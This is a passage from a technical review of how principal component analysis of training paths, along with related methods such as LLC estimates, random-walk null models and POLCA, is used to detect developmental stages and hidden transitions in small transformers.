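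The second form adds more. Its high values occur unusually often where a pair of tokens repeats an earlier pair, which is where an induction head helps. In one example the earlier pair is 56 tokens back. The second component doesn't show this pattern, so here the form isn't just a restatement of that component. The timing also fits, since the form comes just after the stage in which induction heads develop.

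Hoogland and colleagues say that the turn Olsson and colleagues saw corresponds to part of the first form. In this model the first form occurs at step 7,000, while the future induction heads begin to develop their characteristic attention only after step 8,500. If they are right, the turn marks the start of the process that produces induction heads, when earlier-layer heads are learning to attend to the previous token. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, whose PCA path would have been a useful control, but they report only its loss, LLC and behaviour.

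### Stages and forms in a regression model

The second model is a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each sequence has a hidden list of four coefficients, which the study calls a task. The model sees up to eight inputs, each a list of four numbers. The answer for an input is the sum of its four numbers, each multiplied by the matching coefficient, plus noise. The model has to predict each answer from the earlier examples.

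For the PCA, Hoogland and colleagues recorded the full outputs on 1,024 fixed sequences at 5,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, which gives 81,920 numbers per checkpoint. Only a tenth of these are predictions that count towards the loss. The rest are by-products of the architecture that training does not directly optimize, so this path can turn without any change in the model's answers.

| Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development | Form |
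|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best prediction without using the examples | Step 2,500 |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning | Step 34,500 |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse predictions for unusually large inputs | Step 106,100 |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same trend continues | Step 168,900 |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | None found | None |

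During the third and fourth stages, the loss hardly changes but the LLC falls substantially. Many weights in the layers that rescale the model's internal values go to zero, which may explain part of the fall.

Hoogland and colleagues count three of the four boundaries as matched, but the matches are loose. The first form comes 1,500 steps after the end of a stage that lasted only 1,000 steps, and the third comes almost 20,000 steps before its boundary. The fourth form is far from any boundary, and they take it as a hint that the fourth stage has two parts. They set no limit on how far a form may be from a boundary and still count as a match. They also don't interpret any of the four forms, so the evidence linking the forms to what the model was learning is their timing. They trained the regression model with five random seeds, and the stages always came in the same order, though at slightly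 different steps.

A later version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), leaves out trajectory PCA and forms. The researchers use only the LLC to identify the stages, which end at the same steps as before, and they report similar stages in runs with other seeds. The evidence for the stages therefore doesn't depend on the shape of the path. The forms have much less support, particularly in the language model, where the evidence for them comes from one run.

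### Comparing paths with known solutions

PCA on outputs is easier to interpret when researchers know in advance which solutions a model might learn. For *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Timaeus and its collaborators trained 24 transformers on a larger version of the regression problem, with eight coefficients and 16 examples per sequence. Each model's tasks came from a fixed list, which ranged in length from one task to 32,768. One further model received a new task for every sequence. Each longer list included all the tasks on the shorter ones, so the first task was on every list.

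A model can solve this problem in two ways. One is to memorise the list and work out which task fits the examples. With $M$ tasks $\mathbf{t}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{t}_M$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate after examples $(x_j, y_j)$ is a weighted average:

$$\hat{\mathbf{t}} = \frac{\sum_m q_m \mathbf{t}_m}{\sum_m q_m}, \qquad q_m = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - \mathbf{t}_m^\top x_j)^2\right)$$

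The other is ridge regression, which ignores the list and works for any task. With the inputs as rows of a matrix $X$ and the answers in a vector $Y$, its estimate is

$$\hat{\mathbf{t}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Suppose there is only one coefficient, the list contains the values 2 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.125, as in the study. After the example $x = 1$, $y = 1.8$, the memorising solution estimates 2 and ridge regression estimates 1.6. If the true coefficient is 2, the memorising solution is more accurate. But if the true coefficient is 0.9, which isn't on the list, and the example is $x = 1$, $y = 0.9$, the memorising solution still estimates almost exactly 2, while ridge regression estimates 0.8, which is much closer.

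To compare the models, the researchers chose 512 sequences that all used the shared first task. At each checkpoint, they joined a model's 16 predictions for every sequence into one row of 8,192 numbers. They left out the untrained outputs, which the earlier regression study had included. Stacking the rows from 2,203 checkpoints for each of 24 models gave a matrix with 52,872 rows. They call PCA on this matrix joint trajectory PCA. As in the 2022 procedure, all the models share one set of axes. Using only 16 of the 512 sequences gave similar curves.

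They then calculated what the two ideal solutions would predict for the same sequences and projected these predictions onto the same axes. They had not used the ideal solutions to compute the components, but the second component still largely separated the two. The first component followed each model's loss on the shared task. The third to fifth predictions in each sequence influenced the second component most. At that point, a model has seen few examples and the two solutions still disagree considerably.

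Models with very short lists of tasks went straight to the memorising solution. As the lists grew longer, the paths bent increasingly towards ridge regression before turning back to memorisation. Models with up to 128 tasks ended near the memorising solution, and those with at least 362 went to ridge regression and stayed there. The models with 182 and 256 tasks ended in between.

The researchers also tested each model on new tasks, which ridge regression handles well and the memorising solution doesn't. For models with 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, as the models learned a general method and then lost it. The loss was lowest at step 2,570 for the model with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 for the one with 128. These low points coincided with the turns in the second component, and the researchers treat the turns as meaningful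 only because of this agreement.

Two points can be close together in a two-dimensional plot but far apart in function space, particularly here, where the plane captures only 27.5% of the variance. The researchers therefore also measured the model's distance to both solutions using all 8,192 predictions. This is stronger evidence than the shape of the path in the plot, because the model is moving towards a solution that was derived independently of the path.

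### Why a model might abandon the general solution

The study explains the detour as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity that shifts during training. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, in which data gradually shift probability between regions of possible weights. After $n$ samples, the region around a solution with loss $\ell$ and LLC $\lambda$ has a cost, or free energy, of approximately

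$$F = n\ell + \lambda \log n$$

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Since $n$ grows much faster than $\log n$, a simple solution can be more probable at first and a more accurate one later. For example, suppose memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises the LLC by 20. Memorising becomes the more probable solution after about 20,000 samples. If it lowers the loss by only 0.001, the switch comes after about 250,000.

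This matches the pattern in the paths. With a short list, memorising is simpler and more accurate, so there is no reason for a detour. Memorising a longer list takes more complexity and improves accuracy less, so a model should spend longer near ridge regression. To test the explanation, the researchers estimated the LLC of the fully trained models. Among the models that memorised, the LLC rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression at about the list length where the detours began.

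The fit is incomplete. The LLC of the memorising models stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because those models had memorised their lists only approximately. During training, some models' LLC jumped at about the time they turned away from ridge regression, but the jump was weak or absent in models with somewhat longer lists. The formula describes Bayesian inference, and its connection to ordinary training is still an analogy. The formula predicts that any finite list will eventually be worth memorising, yet the models with 362 or more tasks showed no sign of leaving ridge regression by the end of training, at step 150,000. The study doesn't settle whether they were too small, needed more training, or had lost the ability to change.

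## Telling a real change from an artefact

A turn in the path may mean that the model has begun to learn something different, but PCA also bends paths that contain no such change, including the path of a point moving at random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) worked out what the plot looks like for random motion in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*.

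### Why PCA bends a random walk

A random walk has no stages, and each step goes in a new direction regardless of the earlier ones. In thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the walk keeps moving away from its starting point.

Suppose that $n$ checkpoints lie along such a walk, and that all steps have length 1 and are exactly at right angles. Pick any direction in the space the walk covers, and record each checkpoint's coordinate along it. The squared changes in this coordinate from one checkpoint to the next always add up to 1. PCA looks for the direction in which the coordinate varies most. With a fixed total of squared changes, it varies most by moving slowly from one extreme to the other, in half a cosine wave. Scores on the second component must be uncorrelated with those on the first, so they follow the next slowest curve, a full wave.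 In general, for a long walk,

$$z_k(t) \propto \frac{1}{k}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

The factor $1/k$ appears because a faster wave must be smaller to have the same total of squared changes. The variance therefore falls as $1/k^2$, and since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \ldots = \pi^2/6$, the explained variance is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The formula gives 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance for the first three components. The first two together explain 76%, so a high figure doesn't show that training is simple. The formula is for long walks, but a walk with 15 checkpoints already gives 61% and 15%. A walk with three checkpoints gives 75% and 25%, as in the four-token example, where the path also consists of two equal steps at right angles.

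Plotting one sinusoid against another produces a Lissajous curve. For the first two components the curve is a parabola, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. It turns at the middle checkpoint even though nothing has happened there. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that it closely matched the predicted curves. The result doesn't depend on how the random steps are distributed, as long as they spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that Lissajous curves should be the null hypothesis for a training path. They also cite Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023).

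Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the weights of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. In the middle of training, the path of the weights strongly resembled a random walk, with extra variance on the first component. The trained network classified 71% of validation images correctly, so a network can learn even when its path looks like a random walk.

Some kind of turn is unavoidable when PCA covers a single run and the first score rises or falls steadily. The second score has to reverse at least once, because PCA scores are uncorrelated, and two steady trends would be correlated.

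The joint analysis of 2022 is less prone to this problem. When several models share one PCA, the scores only have to be uncorrelated across all the models together, so no individual path has to turn. Three or more independent random walks from a common starting point would appear in the first two components as straight rays, because the differences between the walks account for most of the variance. But models trained on the same text aren't independent, and if they learn things in the same order, their paths can bend together. The one-layer models are an important control because they saw the same text and their paths didn't turn in this way.

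### Explained variance in training

Hoogland and colleagues report explained variances for their two training paths, but don't compare them with those of a random walk. Side by side, the figures are:

| Path | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% |

The comparison is valid only if Hoogland and colleagues centred their data, which they probably did. Without centring, the first three components of a random walk measured from its starting point would have shares of 81%, 9% and 3%. The paper doesn't mention centring, but it describes the matrix analysed as a sample covariance matrix, which implies it. The language model's first score also suggests centring, because it changes from positive to negative between the two forms. Without centring, the first component would probably follow the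 average output and its scores would keep one sign.

The language model's shares are very close to those of a random walk, but that doesn't mean its training is random. A model could learn 1,000 equal groups of tokens one after another, each by the same amount, and never forget any. Its steps would be equally long and at right angles to each other, so its scores and explained variances would be exactly those of the ideal random walk, even though its training is orderly. Its path would turn halfway, although the 500th group is no more important than the 499th. The example is simplified but plausible, since Wang and colleagues found that different tokens' losses drop at different times.

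A mismatch with the random-walk pattern is more informative than a match. Hoogland and colleagues also applied PCA to their language model's position embeddings, the vectors that encode where each token is in the text. The plots gradually became Lissajous curves, but by step 6,400 the first component explained 94.2% of the variance, far more than it would for a plain random walk. They concluded that the embeddings lie roughly along a line, possibly a curved one.

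### Checkpoint spacing

Too few checkpoints can also make a path look sharper than it is. A smooth quarter circle sampled only at its ends and middle becomes two straight lines with a 45° bend between them. With 50 evenly spaced points, every bend is less than 2°.

The full-scale models of 2022 are close to the first case. Their checkpoints are mostly at steps that double each time. The phase change runs from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, a single doubling, so it contains one checkpoint, or two if both ends fall exactly on saved steps. The small models had a checkpoint every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, so they have about 50 checkpoints in the window, or about 40 if it was 1 to 3 billion tokens.

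Hoogland and colleagues say that the sharp turn reported in 2022 is a smooth curve seen with too few checkpoints. This is plausible for the full-scale models, which have so few checkpoints that almost any turn would look sharp. It is less plausible for the small models, which have enough checkpoints for a turn spread evenly over the window to look smooth. If their paths have a sharp corner, the direction must have changed within a few checkpoints, or a few hundred million tokens.

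Checkpoint spacing also affects the components, because every checkpoint counts equally in the PCA. Doubling the step number from 32 to 131,072 gives 13 checkpoints. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the phase change comes about 1–2% of the way through the training of large models, which is around step 2,048, the seventh checkpoint. The turn is therefore near the middle of the saved sequence, where a random walk with equal steps would also turn. The turn may still be real, but its position isn't evidence that it is. Olsson and colleagues also warn that with only 15 points in time, changes that coincide are weaker evidence of a connection.

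### Smoothing and agreement between plots

Smoothing can have the opposite effect and turn a corner into a curve. Hoogland and colleagues replaced each point of the path with a weighted average of its neighbours, using Gaussian (bell-shaped) weights. For the regression model, the standard deviation of the weights rose from 15 to 60. They don't give the unit, but it must be checkpoints, because these were 100 steps apart and a standard deviation of 15 steps would have had no effect. Even the smallest standard deviation was therefore 1,500 steps, longer than the whole first stage (1,000 steps), which makes the first form, at step 2,500, uncertain. For the language model, the standard deviation rose from 50 to 160, or from 500 to 1,600 steps if the unit is the same and they used every checkpoint. Some of the roundness of that path may come from the smoothing.

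They raise the possibility of smoothing artefacts and give three replies. First, they interpret only forms, which must appear in all three plots of component pairs. Second, they measure the distance between the model's unsmoothed outputs and each form, and find that the distance curve has a flat bottom, as the definition of a form requires. Third, the PC scores roughly satisfy the equations that a form implies.

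These are reasonable replies about smoothing, but they don't rule out the random-walk artefact. At the halfway point of an ideal random walk, the plot of the first and second components and the plot of the second and third both have a vertex, with an osculating circle centred on the origin. Only the plot of the first and third components fails the test, because the curve is straight at that point. So agreement between two of the three plots isn't evidence of a real event.

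The other two replies have the same weakness. The distance from a suitable point on the second axis to the random walk also has a flat minimum at the halfway point. The walk even passes the numerical check on the scores, because its second score is at an extreme halfway along. Its first and third scores are both zero there, as they are for the chosen point.

### Further checks and their limits

Plotting each score against training time shows whether a turn is a distinct event or part of one long wave, which is hard to judge in a two-dimensional path. Hoogland and colleagues plotted the scores for their two models alongside those for a simulated random walk of 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. In both models, many scores resembled sinusoids only during certain stages. They also warn against dismissing a plot just because part of it looks like a Lissajous curve.

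A score can depart from a sinusoid because the steps between checkpoints differ in length, and losses change much faster early in training than later. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a random walk with exponentially shrinking steps resembled whole training paths better than one with equal steps. Shrinking steps also move the turn towards the start. A fair simulation should therefore match the real path's number of checkpoints and the distances between successive checkpoints, and randomise only the directions. For a joint PCA, it should include all the models.

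If the simulated path turns at the same place, the turn is weak evidence of a change. If it doesn't, successive changes in the real model are probably related, for instance because it keeps improving on the same tokens for a while. The simulation can't show which tokens those are. It also can't distinguish a random walk from the orderly model with 1,000 groups, because the steps in both are at right angles to each other.

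Adding checkpoints removes corners caused by coarse spacing, but not the bend that a random walk has at any resolution. Researchers also have to save the extra checkpoints during training or retrain the model.

The tokens with the largest weights in a component show which predictions it involves. It is easy to see patterns in a list of extreme examples, so the frequency of any pattern among those tokens should be compared with its frequency in the whole sample. Even a pattern that passes this check may have little to do with the turn, because a component describes variation over the entire run. The difference between the loss vectors just before and just after the turn is more direct evidence, which is why the before-and-after vector of 2022 is useful.

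An independent measure, such as a test of attention patterns, helps most when researchers use it to establish when the change happened before they look at the path. Even then, the change and a turn in the path can coincide by chance in a single run. Stronger evidence comes from altering the training so that the change happens earlier or later, and checking whether the turn moves with it.

### A test on a known transition

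Another way to test the method is to apply it where the answer is already known. *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, a 2025 tutorial from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, does this with modular addition. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The model is a one-layer transformer trained on 80% of the data for 500 epochs (passes through the training data). It first memorised its training examples and did badly on the others, then abruptly learned to generalise, a pattern known as grokking.

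The loss vectors contained the losses on a fixed subset of the validation examples, which the model hadn't trained on. The vectors' PCA path changed direction just when the validation loss dropped sharply and the model began to generalise.

The method therefore finds a large, real transition, but this is an easy case because the mean validation loss already shows the change and comes from the same kind of data as the path. The tutorial also doesn't compare the path with a random walk or with the path of a model that never generalises. It shows that a known transition can produce a turn, but users of the method usually have to infer an unknown transition from a turn.

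### What two components can hide

The absence of a turn is also hard to interpret. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, 29% of the variance lies outside the first two components, so a plot of those two could miss a change. A change can also be hard to see in the losses themselves, because predicting one token may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) addresses this with POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), which splits the change in each token's loss into contributions from different directions in weight space.

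1. At regular intervals during training, find the directions in which the average loss curves most sharply, keeping each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. Discard any along which the average loss rises over the whole run.
2. For each token $x$ and direction $b$, estimate how much the movement of the weights $\theta$ along $b$ changed the token's loss $\ell$:

$$\Delta \ell_b(x) \approx \left(b \cdot \nabla \ell(x;\theta_t)\right)\left(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\right)$$

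3. Add up these changes over time to get a curve for each token, and group tokens whose curves have similar shapes. Do this separately for every direction, so that one token can belong to several groups.

The first factor in the formula is the slope of the token's loss along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved along $b$. If the slope is −0.5 and the weights move by 0.2, this movement lowers the token's loss by 0.1. The full method adds a correction for curvature.

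Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They measured the loss on 5,000 output digits every 20 steps and used 50 directions. Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated them by position, such as tens or hundreds, but didn't isolate the skill of carrying a 1. Only 51% of the digits in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% using POLCA.

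They also counted how many groups had their breakthrough, the point where a curve bends most abruptly, after step 1,000, when the mean loss had levelled off. On average, 35.5% of POLCA's groups did, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary losses. The comparison of best groups somewhat favours POLCA, because it makes a separate set of groups for each direction, which gives it more chances to produce a very pure one.

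For English, the researchers trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens. They discarded four of the 30 directions because the average loss rose along them. In 22 of the other 26, at least one group could be described by one or two parts of speech. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, nouns that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from similar-looking nouns, such as items in a list. The researchers refined the labels by hand, so the descriptions involve some judgement.

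The study compares ways of grouping loss curves and doesn't test PCA. Later components of a loss-vector PCA might reveal some of the same skills. But the carrying result shows that a model can acquire a distinct skill without producing a distinct group of loss curves, so the model may be learning something new even where the path is smooth.

POLCA has drawbacks that per-token loss PCA avoids. It needs gradients and frequent checkpoints as well as losses. Kangaslahti and colleagues have tried it only on small models, and they caution that a single direction may mix several concepts. The directions are specific to one model's weights, so they can't serve as common axes for models of different sizes.
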